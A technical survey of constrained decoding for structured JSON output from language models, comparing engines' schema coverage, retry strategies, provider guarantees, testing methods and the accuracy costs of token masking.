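For each engine, the benchmark reports declared coverage, the share of schemas the engine accepts without an error, and empirical coverage, the share for which the output also passes the validator. The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage. It estimates how reliably an engine produces valid output once it has accepted a schema.

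The table gives declared coverage, then empirical coverage, in percent. "Easy" GitHub schemas have 10 to 30 fields, "medium" 30 to 100 and "hard" 100 to 500.

| Engine | Function calls | GitHub easy | GitHub medium | GitHub hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 100 / 90 | 100 / 65 | 100 / 38 | 100 / 13 |
| Guidance | 98 / 96 | 90 / 86 | 79 / 69 | 60 / 41 |
| llama.cpp | 98 / 95 | 85 / 75 | 77 / 57 | 61 / 39 |
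| XGrammar | 100 / 93 | 91 / 79 | 79 / 52 | 69 / 28 |
| Outlines | 99 / 95 | 86 / 59 | 72 / 29 | 47 / 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 / 89 | 30 / 29 | 13 / 12 | 9 / 9 |

Function-calling schemas are small and simple, and every engine did well on them. On the hard schemas, even the best engine produced a valid document less than half the time. Across all eight collections, weighted by the number of schemas in each, Guidance covered about 75%, llama.cpp 68% and Outlines 47%. The model with no enforcement covered 52%, more than Outlines. The main problem with Outlines was speed, as lists with length limits and `enum` fields often took it between 40 seconds and 10 minutes.

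OpenAI's row comes from the company's own models, so its empirical coverage isn't comparable with the others. Even so, of the hard schemas, OpenAI accepted only 9%, but every answer for those was valid. XGrammar accepted 69% and produced a valid document for 28%. OpenAI's approach is safer for a programmer, because a rejected schema causes an error on the first request, while the system is still in development. An accepted schema that the engine enforces only partly may cause its first error months later.

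Several of the benchmark's authors develop Guidance, which came out ahead. The benchmark also checked only one output per schema, so if an engine ignored a rule and the model happened to follow it anyway, the schema counted as covered.

### Too strict and too loose

Geng and colleagues looked for rules that an engine gets wrong using the official JSON Schema Test Suite, which people normally use to check validators. Each of its 45 categories covers one feature of JSON Schema, and each test case pairs a schema with documents marked valid or invalid. To pass, an engine must be able to generate every valid document and block every invalid one.

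An under-constrained engine allows documents that the schema forbids. If the support desk adds `"minimum": 0` to `refund_amount` and the engine ignores the keyword, the model can still write −49.90. A validator outside the engine will catch this, and the program can ask again. Without a validator, the desk may charge the customer a second time instead of refunding them.

An over-constrained engine blocks documents that the schema allows. If the schema makes `refund_amount` optional but the engine forces the model to write every field, the output for a customer who only wants a password reset will include a refund amount. Over-constraint is the harder error to find because this output passes every validator, and a dashboard would show 100% validity.

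The table counts the categories, out of 45, in which each kind of failure occurred at least once:

| Failure | Outlines | llama.cpp | XGrammar | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine rejects the schema | 42 | 37 | 3 | 25 |
| Over-constrained | 16 | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| Under-constrained | 8 | 7 | 38 | 1 |

XGrammar rejected almost no schemas but accepted invalid documents in 38 categories of the test suite. Guidance accepted invalid documents in only one category but rejected at least one schema in 25 categories. Even Guidance passed every test in only 13 categories. The suite gives rare features as much weight as common ones, so these counts don't predict how often a typical program will fail.

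Geng and colleagues accept that an engine can legitimately leave some rules to the model if its developers document this. Often they don't, so the program needs its own validator.

### Checking afterwards and trying again

A program that has to run a validator anyway could drop the engine and rely on the validator alone. In *Good-Enough Structured Generation* (NeurIPS 2025 workshop), Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick tested this on all 9,558 schemas. The model writes without a mask, and a validator checks the output. If the output fails, the program sends the validator's error message back to the model and asks again, up to five times.

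| Model | Method | Schemas covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Provider's enforcement | 50.2% | 1.7 s |
| GPT-5 nano | Retry from scratch | 94% | 4.1 s |
| GPT-5 nano | Retry with the error message | 94% | 3.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Provider's enforcement | 77.9% | 1.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Retry from scratch | 97% | 3.2 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Retry with the error message | 98% | 3.1 s |

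*Good-Enough Structured Generation* reports that retrying typically adds one to three seconds per schema. Most of the coverage came from the first attempt, which succeeded on 86% of schemas for GPT-5 nano and 91% for Gemini.

Format failures tend to repeat, so later retries helped less. After up to five retries, GPT-5 nano still had no valid answer for 6% of the schemas.

The error message made almost no difference on most collections. On the GitHub schemas with over 100 fields, it raised coverage by 4 to 6 points compared with retrying from scratch. It would probably help little with a small schema like the ticket's, though including it adds almost no overhead.

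Coverage counts a schema as a failure if the provider refuses to accept it, and Geng and colleagues' figures suggest that refusals made up most of OpenAI's failures. These results therefore don't show that constrained decoders write invalid answers half the time. A programmer can see a refusal at once and rewrite the schema. The GPT-5 nano figures also seem inconsistent. Its coverage for each collection, in runs with reasoning switched on, works out at about 64% overall, well above the headline 50.2%.

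With enforcement on, GPT-5 nano covered 73.9% of the easy GitHub schemas but only 60.9% of the trivial ones, which have fewer than ten fields. The features a schema uses seem to matter as much as its size.

Lee and colleagues attribute part of the gap to theory, since JSON Schema can express rules that no context-free grammar can. They give `if`/`then`/`else` and numeric limits such as `minimum` as examples. But a grammar can describe numbers above a fixed minimum, and current engines handle length limits with counters, so many of these gaps come from unfinished engineering. A better example of a rule beyond context-free grammars is `uniqueItems`, which requires a list, such as the ticket's tags, to have no repeats. It comes from a case study on the JSON Schema website about .txt, a company that develops constrained decoding tools.

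Lee and colleagues acknowledge limits to their results. JSON is common in training data, so free generation would probably do worse on an unfamiliar format. The benchmark also counts every schema once, while real traffic may concentrate on schemas that constrained decoders handle well.

### What the engines' developers reply

The developers mainly respond that the engines have improved. Li and colleagues report 100% schema accuracy for XGrammar-2 on function calls. This is consistent with the older XGrammar doing poorly in the test suite, because function-calling schemas use few of the features that caused problems there.

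Hosted services also improved quickly. Comparing the two studies gives a rough idea of how much, with each figure showing the share of schemas that ended in a valid answer with the provider's enforcement on:

| Schemas | OpenAI, Geng | OpenAI, Lee | Gemini, Geng | Gemini, Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 89% | 97.0% | 86% | 97.1% |
| GitHub easy | 29% | 73.9% | 7% | 89.0% |
| GitHub medium | 12% | 59.2% | under 1% | 75.7% |
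| GitHub hard | 9% | 33.4% | under 1% | 44.5% |

The studies used different models and may have prepared the schemas differently, but a rise from 7% to 89% is too big for those differences to explain. OpenAI's switch to llguidance may explain part of its gain. All published coverage figures, including these, go out of date within months.

A second reply, from .txt's blog, is that tests should compare the accuracy of constrained and unconstrained models instead of measuring coverage, because a schema-compliant answer is worthless if it is wrong. That is a fair criticism of the coverage figures in both studies, which measure only whether the output was valid. Geng and colleagues also compared accuracy on three reasoning tasks, and every constrained engine did at least as well as the unconstrained model. But coverage still matters, because a team can't benefit from better accuracy if the engine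 rejects its schema.

### What the providers promise

OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, says that answers will always follow the supplied schema, with no need to validate the format or retry. AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models* says that enforcing a schema in Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from several companies, eliminates retry loops and the need for custom parsing and validation.

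OpenAI guarantees output that matches the schema only for a subset of JSON Schema, according to its launch post, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*. The output may still break the schema if the model refuses an unsafe request or reaches the token limit. The response includes a marker for refusals, so a program can detect them without reading the text. The first request with a new schema also takes longer, usually by less than ten seconds but by up to a minute for a complex schema.

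OpenAI's subset shapes how people write schemas. vLLM's *Tool Calling*, part of the documentation for a widely used open-source model server, describes the style. Every object sets `additionalProperties` to false and lists all its fields as required. A field that would otherwise be optional allows the value `null` instead:

```
"refund_amount": {"type": ["number", "null"]}
```

The ticket schema already follows this style, because it has no optional fields and uses 0 for "no refund requested". A team converting an older schema must also change the program that reads the answers, since it will now receive nulls where fields used to be missing.

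Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, returns an empty result with a named error if the model uses up its validation retries, according to rickhigh in *Claude Agent SDK*. This can happen when the schema is complex or the task is ambiguous. The program has to check for the error before it reads the answer.

Some developers don't trust the providers' guarantees. Carrick's *Benchmarking LLM Structured Outputs*, a post by a developer of a code-analysis tool, calls the providers' feature a "best-effort suggestion". The tool first tries to parse the answer directly. If that fails, it strips code fences, then looks for a list inside the surrounding text, then tries to clean up the answer with text patterns. If nothing works, it drops the answer. A working mask prevents code fences around a JSON object, so if fences still appear, enforcement was off or incomplete for those requests.

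### When the server doesn't apply the mask

That can easily happen with function calling in vLLM. A request can name the function the model must call, require at least one call, or leave the choice to the model with the setting `auto`. Agents mostly need `auto` because they sometimes have to reply in plain text.

According to an earlier edition of vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the server enforced the schema only for named or required calls. With `auto`, the model generated unconstrained text, and a parser extracted the function calls from it. Programmers could still mark a function as `strict`, as they would with OpenAI, but the server ignored the setting without raising an error, so a program written for OpenAI would run without the schema guarantee.

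The newer edition does enforce schemas under `auto`, but only if at least one function sets `strict` to true and the model's parser supports it. If the parser is unsupported, the server falls back to best-effort extraction and doesn't reject the request, according to NVIDIA's *Structural Tag*, the documentation for a system that runs servers like vLLM.

Some gaps are deliberate. For the Kimi K3 model, vLLM's *structural tag registry* leaves a field unconstrained if its type is missing or is a choice of several types, so that it never blocks a valid call. But the recommended way to write an optional field in a strict schema is as a choice of two types, such as a number or null. A team that follows this advice therefore seems to lose enforcement on those fields with this model.

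Enabling enforcement everywhere causes other problems. In June 2026, a user reported in the NVIDIA forum post *The latest community version appears to be buggy* that a new version of vLLM had broken several models. A reply explained that the project had enabled enforcement for many common models and then partly reversed the change. In July, a user reported in the Hugging Face post *tool_choice* that GLM-5.2 crashed or hung whenever a function call was required. According to the user's analysis, the model writes special tokens that the grammar doesn't include. With four functions and no token limit, requests ran until the client stopped waiting.

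Upgrades can break a working setup. In *Nvcr.io/nvidia/vllm:26.07-py3 — tool-calling requests 500 due to xgrammar/transformers version*, a user reports a failure with settings that had worked on an earlier release. Installing a different version of XGrammar got tool calls working again.

Some failures start outside the decoder. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traced Kimi K2's main problem to the prompt. The server had dropped an argument that tells the prompt template to open the model's turn, so the model often lacked the signal to reply or call a function. A token mask could have made the model's function calls valid, but it couldn't have restored the missing instruction.

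### Two vendors' tests

Ubicloud, a cloud company that hosts open models, measured how schema enforcement affects function calls on its own service. According to its *Fixing Tool-Call Accuracy in vLLM*, the company had maintained a modified copy of vLLM to reach 100% schema accuracy with Kimi and DeepSeek models. Version 0.31 of vLLM made the modified copy unnecessary for the newer models.

Blanco (2026), in *vLLM 0.31 llega a 100% de precisión en tool calling*, reports that 92% of Kimi K2.6's function calls met their schema on vLLM 0.28 without enforcement, and all of them did on version 0.31 with enforcement. The benchmark, published by Kimi's developer Moonshot AI, sends 2,000 requests and also scores whether the model calls a function at the right moments, which schema accuracy doesn't measure.

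Blanco attributes many such errors to habits from training. A model may call `search_web` where the program offers `web_search`, or fill in `city_name` instead of `location`. A mask blocks both errors. The server still leaves the mask off by default because it breaks some models, including gpt-oss-20b and Qwen 3.6. Ubicloud changed the vLLM version and the enforcement setting together, so some of the gain could come from other fixes, although a working mask should give 100%.

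Some failures appear only when many people use a server at once. Manikandan Kurup tested for these in *Structured Output Reliability at Scale*, a tutorial for the cloud company DigitalOcean. *DigitalOcean measured structured output under load, and its own managed endpoint slipped* (2026), on the directory APIs.io, summarizes the results. Kurup used four kinds of schema, including a simple classification and a list of objects. The first server was a single GPU running vLLM with XGrammar, and Kurup raised the load from 1 to 400 simultaneous requests.

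On this server, every returned answer met its schema, even with 270 requests waiting in the queue. Kurup then ran the same test on DigitalOcean's managed service, where customers can't see which engine or batching rules are used. Under load, the share of valid answers fell from 1.00 to about 0.85 because the service ended some answers early. At that rate, a support desk with 10,000 tickets a day would get about 1,500 unusable answers. A test that sent one request at a time would have missed these failures.

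The result deserves some trust because it reflects badly on the company's own product. However, it covers only one service at one time and leaves out requests that timed out, which would lower the rate further if counted.

Kurup also found that XGrammar silently ignored three constraints written without a type, although another engine enforced them. The programmer had requested strict mode in both cases.

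### An acceptance test

A quick trial won't find most of these faults. In *How to Get Reliable Structured Data Out of an LLM*, Pawar (2026) describes building a tool that turns résumés into structured data. Ordinary parsing code works on the first ten test cases, but around request 400 the model returns eight list items where the schema allows five, or drops a field. If one request in 400 fails, ten test cases will all pass more than 97% of the time.

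Statistics gives a simple rule for how many tests are enough. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

Setting this to 0.05 gives $np = \ln 20 \approx 3$. So if $n$ trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Three hundred trials without a failure put the rate below 1%, and 3,000 put it below 0.1%. For the support desk, 0.1% would still mean up to ten bad tickets a day.

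By this rule, Ubicloud's perfect score on 2,000 requests is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.15%, or higher if some of those requests didn't call for a function. A test with one failure still gives a bound, but a higher one, about $4.7/n$. One failure in 3,000 runs is therefore consistent with a rate of up to 0.16%.

The rule assumes that the trials resemble real traffic and are independent of each other. Sending ten tickets 300 times each at temperature 0 amounts to little more than ten trials. The desk needs 3,000 different tickets, including long ones and ones in other languages, and should send them at the busiest rate it expects. At the speeds worked out earlier for a batch of 64, generating all the 40-token answers would take under two minutes.

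For each response, the test should make its checks in the order that Kurup recommends:

1. Did the answer finish? The response usually includes the reason generation stopped, so the program can count truncated answers. Refusals belong in this step too.
2. Does the answer parse?
3. Does it meet the schema, according to a validator that is separate from the engine and doesn't convert types?
4. Do the values make sense? For example, a refund shouldn't exceed the amount the customer was billed.

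The desk should count each kind of failure separately and divide by all the requests it sent, including those that timed out or returned a server error. A rate based only on returned answers can look perfect even if the server drops one request in ten.

These checks can't find an engine that is too strict, because its answers are always valid. To find one, the desk can use the method of the JSON Schema Test Suite. The desk writes a few dozen correct answers by hand, including unusual ones such as a refund of 0 or an amount with no decimals, and checks that the engine would allow each of them. It also writes wrong answers and checks that the engine would block them. This test doesn't need a model, so it can run every time someone changes the schema or upgrades the server.

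In production, the right response depends on which check failed. A truncated answer needs a higher token limit, because a retry with the same limit will probably stop at the same place. An answer that fails the parser or the schema is worth retrying with the validator's message attached, but it also points to a bug, since a working mask should have prevented it. A person should read the tickets the model refused.

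Retries also add load, which is a problem when load caused the failure. If an overloaded service cuts off 15% of its answers and the program resends those requests all at once, the service receives 15% more requests. Limiting the number of retries and increasing the delay between them limits the extra load.

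## Keeping the content right when the format is enforced

A token mask can make a wrong answer more likely, because it ignores how probable the valid continuations of a token are.

### How a mask can pick the wrong team

Suppose that when the model writes the value of `team` for the double-billing ticket, it gives the token `account` a probability of 0.6 and `billing` 0.4. The mask allows both because both are labels on the list. After `account`, the model gives 0.9 to `ing`, because "accounting" is a sensible name for a team that handles refunds, and 0.1 to the closing quotation mark. After `billing`, it gives 0.9 to the closing quotation mark.

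| First token | Probability | Chance of a valid label from there | Product | Share of valid answers | Share with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `account` | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 14% | 60% |
| `billing` | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 86% | 40% |

If the model wrote freely and the program kept only the valid answers, 86% of those answers would be `billing`, because 0.36 is 86% of 0.42. With masking, `billing` is the answer only 40% of the time. Once the model has written `account`, the mask blocks `ing` and leaves only the closing quotation mark, so the ticket goes to the team that resets passwords. Greedy decoding would send it there every time.

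Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give a formula for the size of this effect. They define the feasible mass $\alpha_t$ as the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step $t$. Masking divides the probability of each chosen token by the feasible mass at that step, so a whole valid answer $w$ ends up with

$$P_{\text{mask}}(w) = \frac{P(w)}{\prod_t \alpha_t}$$

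For `account` this is 0.06 / (1 × 0.1) = 0.6, and for `billing` it is 0.36 / (1 × 0.9) = 0.4. The answers that gain most are those for which the mask removed the most probability.

Reddy and colleagues measure the damage with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ more. They call the sum of $\log(1/\alpha_t)$ over all steps the "projection tax". In the example it averages 1.42. Some of that is unavoidable because the model often writes invalid labels, so even the correct 14/86 split diverges from it by $\log(1/0.42) = 0.87$.

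Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed the effect with a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They prompted Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and about 90% of its outputs did. Then they enforced a grammar that accepts every five-digit string starting with 1 but only one string starting with 0, `00000`. The share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%, because the model began with 0 about half the time and the grammar then allowed only `00000`, which ends in 0.

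### Corrections and what they cost

One correction is to drop the mask and use rejection sampling, which draws whole answers from the model and discards the invalid ones. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes it as a common method. Retrying from scratch, as Lee and colleagues' program did, is equivalent, so it also keeps the model's own proportions among valid answers. In the example, this takes 1/0.42, or about 2.4, tries per ticket on average, but it would take about a thousand if the model met the grammar only one time in a thousand.

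A method that keeps the mask has to weight each token by what is likely to follow it:

$$Q(v \mid w) = \frac{P(v \mid w)\, c(wv)}{\sum_{v'} P(v' \mid w)\, c(wv')}$$

Here $w$ is the text so far, $v$ is a candidate token, and $c(wv)$ is the probability that the model would finish with a valid answer if it continued from $wv$ without a mask. Park and colleagues call $c$ the expected future grammaticality. With $c$ at 0.1 for `account` and 0.9 for `billing`, the formula gives the correct 14% and 86%. Ordinary masking treats every $c$ above zero as 1. Computing $c$ exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, and for a long answer there are far too many to add up.

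The ASAp algorithm learns $c$ from its own attempts, starting with ordinary masking. During each attempt it records how much probability the mask removed at each step, and afterwards it lowers its estimate of $c$ at every point the attempt passed through. Suppose the first attempt produces `account`, and the record indicates that only 0.1 of the probability after that token was valid. On the next attempt, `account` gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and `billing`, still untried, gets 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the share of `account` drops from 60% to 13%. After an attempt that goes through `billing`, the shares settle at 14% for `account` and 86% for `billing`.

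Park and colleagues ran ASAp and plain masking 2,000 times each on each of 36 programming and sentence-parsing problems with Mistral-7B. ASAp came closer to the model's own proportions on the two sets of programming problems, but this didn't always produce more correct programs. On one problem ASAp was right 1,588 times and masking 12. On another ASAp was right 69 times and masking 363, because masking's bias favored the most likely answer.

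ASAp also learns slowly. According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), it can avoid an error only after encountering it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, present SHIM, a method that trains once, before any requests arrive. The language model first writes 1,000 answers without a mask. For every token, SHIM records the state of the parser and lexer, and whether the finished answer was valid. It then trains a small statistical model on these records to estimate $c$. During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of the estimate to the logit of each allowed token. The mask still applies, so the format guarantee is unaffected.

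On 14 small grammars for logical formulas, a simple version of SHIM came closer to the model's proportions than masking on 12. It averaged 2.5 seconds per answer, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. It also beat masking on three of four database queries, where ASAp averaged 80 seconds. With one full SQL grammar, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single answer. Özgü and colleagues measured only how well the proportions matched, not whether the answers were right more often. Each combination of model and grammar needs its own training run of up to five minutes, on top of the 1,000 samples, so SHIM would suit a support desk with one schema better than an agent whose tools change with every request.

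Another approach generates several answers in parallel and compares them as they grow. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) start with the sample-and-test loop that llguidance's developers avoided because of its worst case, but they remove each invalid token before drawing again. This gives exactly the same distribution as masking and typically needs only two or three checks.

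To correct the distortion as well, the program needs the feasible mass, which it can no longer read off a complete mask. So it keeps drawing until it finds a second valid token, and computes

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{1 - \psi}{n + 1}$$

where $\psi$ is the total probability of the tokens it rejected before the first valid one, and $n$ is the number of rejections in both rounds. This estimate is right on average. After `account`, where the true feasible mass is 0.1, the program rejects `ing` first with probability 0.9 and gets an estimate of 0.05. With probability 0.09 it draws the quotation mark first and then rejects `ing`, which gives 0.5, and with probability 0.01 it draws the quotation mark twice, which gives 1. The average is 0.045 + 0.045 + 0.01 = 0.1.

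Sequential Monte Carlo uses these estimates to drop weak partial answers and duplicate strong ones. Out of ten partial answers, six on average would start with `account` and four with `billing`. Weighting each `account` answer by 0.1 and each `billing` answer by 0.9 gives totals of 0.6 and 3.6, which brings `billing`'s share back to 86%.

Lipkin and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, using five partial answers at a time. The table gives accuracy and seconds per example:

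| Task | No enforcement | Enforcement, uncorrected | Enforcement, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to SQL | 53.0%, 0.8 s | 56.9%, 1.1 s | 60.8%, 5.3 s |
| JSON documents | 68.3%, 2.4 s | 78.1%, 3.8 s | 90.3%, 10.5 s |
| Planning goals | 3.2%, 1.1 s | 18%, 0.8 s | 52.8%, 2.6 s |
| Text patterns | 57.0%, 0.1 s | 99.3%, 0.1 s | 99.0%, 0.4 s |

The JSON row counts schema-valid documents, whether or not their content is accurate. Its uncorrected score is below 100% because the checker could detect only some violations before the document was complete. On SQL, rejection sampling (drawing ten whole answers and discarding the invalid ones) reached 60.0% in 2.8 seconds, so the correction gained almost nothing over it. *TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) notes that sequential Monte Carlo runs well in parallel on a GPU but takes more memory.

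For the ticket router, the easiest correction is to list the four labels in the prompt. The model then rarely starts to write "accounting", so the mask redistributes little probability.

### What the accuracy tests found

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that requiring a format makes answers worse. The researchers tested five models of that time on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, with nine variants of each prompt. The models answered in free text, in a format that the prompt requested, or in JSON mode, a provider setting that guarantees parseable JSON but not a particular schema. A separate language model extracted the final answers, so that parsing errors wouldn't count against free text.

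The table shows accuracy on three tasks, first in free text and then in JSON mode. The tasks are school arithmetic from GSM8K, a standard benchmark, then joining the last letters of several words, and finally choosing among 49 diagnoses for a patient.

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 76.6% / 29.9% | 89.3% / 47.8% | 74.7% / 65.4% |
| Last letters | 56.7% / 1.8% | 65.4% / 0.7% | 70.1% / 7.6% |
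| Diagnosis | 44.1% / 51.9% | 41.6% / 84.9% | 12.0% / 22.6% |

JSON mode was far worse on the reasoning tasks and better on diagnosis. Much of the loss came from field order. On the last-letters task, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the `answer` field before the `reason` field in every JSON-mode response, so it answered before reasoning.

Other losses came from the prompt. Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% on arithmetic when the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields, and 23.4% when it specified them. About 60% of its JSON answers on that task failed to parse, which probably explains much of the drop. A working mask would have prevented those parsing failures.

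Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with full schema enforcement. It scored 91.7% on arithmetic, compared with 94.6% in free text, and 86.1% on last letters, compared with 83.1% in free text. Both gaps are smaller than the spread of the free-text scores across prompts.

The company .txt, which develops Outlines, disputed the study in a blog post later in 2024. It argued that the structured runs had worse prompts than the free-text runs. With comparable prompts, it reported, the structured answers were at least as accurate on the same reasoning tasks. The company sells structured generation, so it has an interest in this result. Geng and colleagues also found no loss of accuracy on three reasoning tasks, but several of them develop Guidance.

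Chavan, who compared the two engines' speed, also measured their effect on content. The 14 tasks covered writing JSON, following a schema, calling functions and extracting data from documents. Each of the five models ran every task with no mask, with Outlines, and with XGrammar, always using greedy decoding. The content score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when field values match and function calls are correct.

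| Model | Schema-valid, no mask | Content, no mask | Content, Outlines | Content, XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 0.871 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 0.771 | 0.929 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 0.777 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.9% | 0.929 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

With either engine, every answer was schema-valid. Content scores rose largely because the formats were fixed. Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini read a receipt correctly but scored zero because they wrote the prices as strings such as `"4.98"`, or with a dollar sign. When the mask forced them to write numbers, they gave the correct prices.

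One task called for two functions, a web search and an email, but the schema required at least one call, so the mask couldn't enforce both. Qwen3-0.6B called only the search, with or without a mask. Llama-3.2-1B with XGrammar made both calls and got full marks even though the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", because the scoring checked only that the email had a body.

With only fourteen tasks, each one is worth about seven percentage points, and Qwen3-0.6B's whole shortfall with XGrammar comes from the missing email. The table is good evidence that masks fix the output format of small models, but the test is too small to rank the two engines.

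Reddy and colleagues found large losses on harder problems. They used 500 competition-style math problems to separate the effect of mentioning a schema from the effect of enforcing it. The schema asked for a list of `steps` and then an `answer`, so the models could reason before they answered. They used XGrammar for the masking.

| Model | Free text | Schema in the prompt | Schema in the prompt and enforced |
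|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% |

In one paper's tests, mentioning the schema lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 points in any of six models, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 9 to 28 points. The paper attributes this to low feasible mass.

JSON escaping may explain part of it. The answers to these problems often contain LaTeX fractions. Because `\f` is a valid JSON escape, a mask lets the model write `\frac` with one backslash, and the parser then silently corrupts it. The same happens to `\times`. Truncation may account for a few more points, since only 91% to 98% of the enforced answers met the schema in a separate timed run.

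The GSM8K results fit this explanation, because the answers there are plain numbers. Reddy and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it was also valid. By that measure, enforcement beat prompting alone for five of the six models. The exception was the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, which fell from 91.1% with prompting alone to 86.4% with enforcement.

The measured losses are smaller on models from 2025, though the tasks are also easier. Enforcement lowered GPT-OSS 120B's score on Li's restaurant orders by 1.7 points, or about five orders in 300. It lowered Qwen3-4B's exact-match rate by about four points in the STAGE tests but caused no loss in Chavan's. None of these studies compared a large 2026 model with and without enforcement on hard reasoning, so the dispute is still open for the models that most companies would now choose. Still, the older results suggest that enforcement helps when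 the model only has to copy or choose a value, and can hurt when the model has to work the value out.

### Reasoning before the mask starts

If masking interferes with reasoning, the model can reason without the mask first and then write its output under it. CRANE (Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) alternates between free reasoning and constrained output within one answer, and XGrammar-2's tags also allow this switching. Reddy and colleagues object that such methods reduce to ordinary masking when the format must start at the first token, as in the arguments of a function call.

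Their own method, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, uses two requests. The model first answers in free text, then receives the question and this draft and writes the final JSON under a mask. For the ticket, the draft might be "The customer paid twice for March and wants $49.90 back, so this is for billing." With this draft in context, the model is much more likely to write `billing` than `account`, and the mask blocks less of what it would otherwise write. On the math problems, the average feasible mass rose from 0.46 to 0.82 for the 1B model and from 0.79 to 0.87 for the 14B model.

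Drafting first scored higher than direct enforcement for all six models on all four benchmarks, by an average of 10.6 points. On GSM8K, the 1B model rose from 15.2% to 39.0% and the 14B model from 86.4% to 95.2%. The second request can also go to a smaller model. With a 7B model writing the drafts and a 1.5B model writing the JSON, accuracy was about 91%, higher than the 14B model's accuracy with a mask alone.

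The draft's accuracy also limits the accuracy of the final answer. The second step corrected a wrong draft at most 3.3% of the time, and it preserved a correct one only 73% to 84% of the time. The 14B model's drafts were correct on 76.0% of the math problems, but its final answers were correct on only 58.6%. Copying a finished answer into JSON takes no reasoning, so this loss looks like a transcription problem, and backslashes are again a likely cause.

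The extra text accounts for part of the gain. When Reddy and colleagues gave both methods the same total tokens, the 1.5B model's gain on the math problems fell from 23.2 points to 3.4. With the 8B model, a 256-token draft gained only 0.6 points, while a 1,024-token draft gained 6.2.

Drafting added a reported 13% to the total time for the 7B model, but that was for 500 problems in one batch. A program that needs a single answer also has to wait for the whole draft, which takes 2.5 seconds for 100 tokens at 25 ms each.

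Reasoning models already write a kind of draft, but this may not be enough to keep their answers correct when the format is enforced. Reddy and colleagues tested a 1.5B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It solved 63.2% of the math problems in free text, but 51.2% when a mask was applied only to the final answer. When a second model of the same size wrote the JSON from the first model's draft, the score was 62.6%. This is one very small model, but the test is easy to repeat, and teams that rely on a reasoning model should run it before assuming that enforcement doesn't reduce accuracy.

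Tam and colleagues had tried a similar two-step process in 2024, without a mask in the second step. Its accuracy was nearly identical to that of free text for most models.

### Field names as instructions

Field names also affect the content, because the model generates each value based on the text before it, including the field's name. A mask forces that name into the answer even if the model would have written something else.

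Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, tested this with seven open models. Every answer had a reasoning field followed by an answer field, and XGrammar enforced the format. Le changed only the name of the reasoning field, from `steps` to a full sentence that told the model to solve the problem step by step and show all its reasoning. The new name appeared in the schema shown in the prompt, in the schema the engine enforced, in both, or in neither. These are the scores on GSM8K for four of the models:

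| Model | Neither | Enforced schema only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 89.1% | 84.2% | 88.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4% | 69.8% | 77.0% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5% | 48.5% | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 76.4% | 82.2% | 82.8% |

When only the enforced schema used the longer name, Qwen2.5-7B gained 7.8 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost 12.1. Llama-3.2-3B likely lost points because the prompt specified a field called `steps` and the mask then forced a different one. When the prompt and the enforced schema both used the longer name, Llama-3.2-3B did better than with `steps`.

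Changing the prompt was the safer option. It raised the GSM8K score of all seven models, and for six of them the gain was too large to be chance. On the harder math problems, most effects were too small to tell from noise. Changing only the enforced name had two clear effects, both losses, including one of 17.8 points for the DeepSeek model.

Le studied only math problems, where a reminder to reason is useful, so the size of these effects won't carry over to ticket routing. The safest lesson is to keep the schema in the prompt identical to the one the engine enforces. The two can stop matching unnoticed when a developer renames a field in the code and nobody updates the prompt. Clear field names also help, since `refund_amount` gives the model more information than `amt` and adds only a few forced tokens.

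### Writing a schema that leaves room for the right answer

Where a value takes some working out, the schema should put a reasoning field before it:

```
{"reason": "Paid twice for March, wants one payment back",
 "team": "billing", "urgent": true, "refund_amount": 49.90}
```

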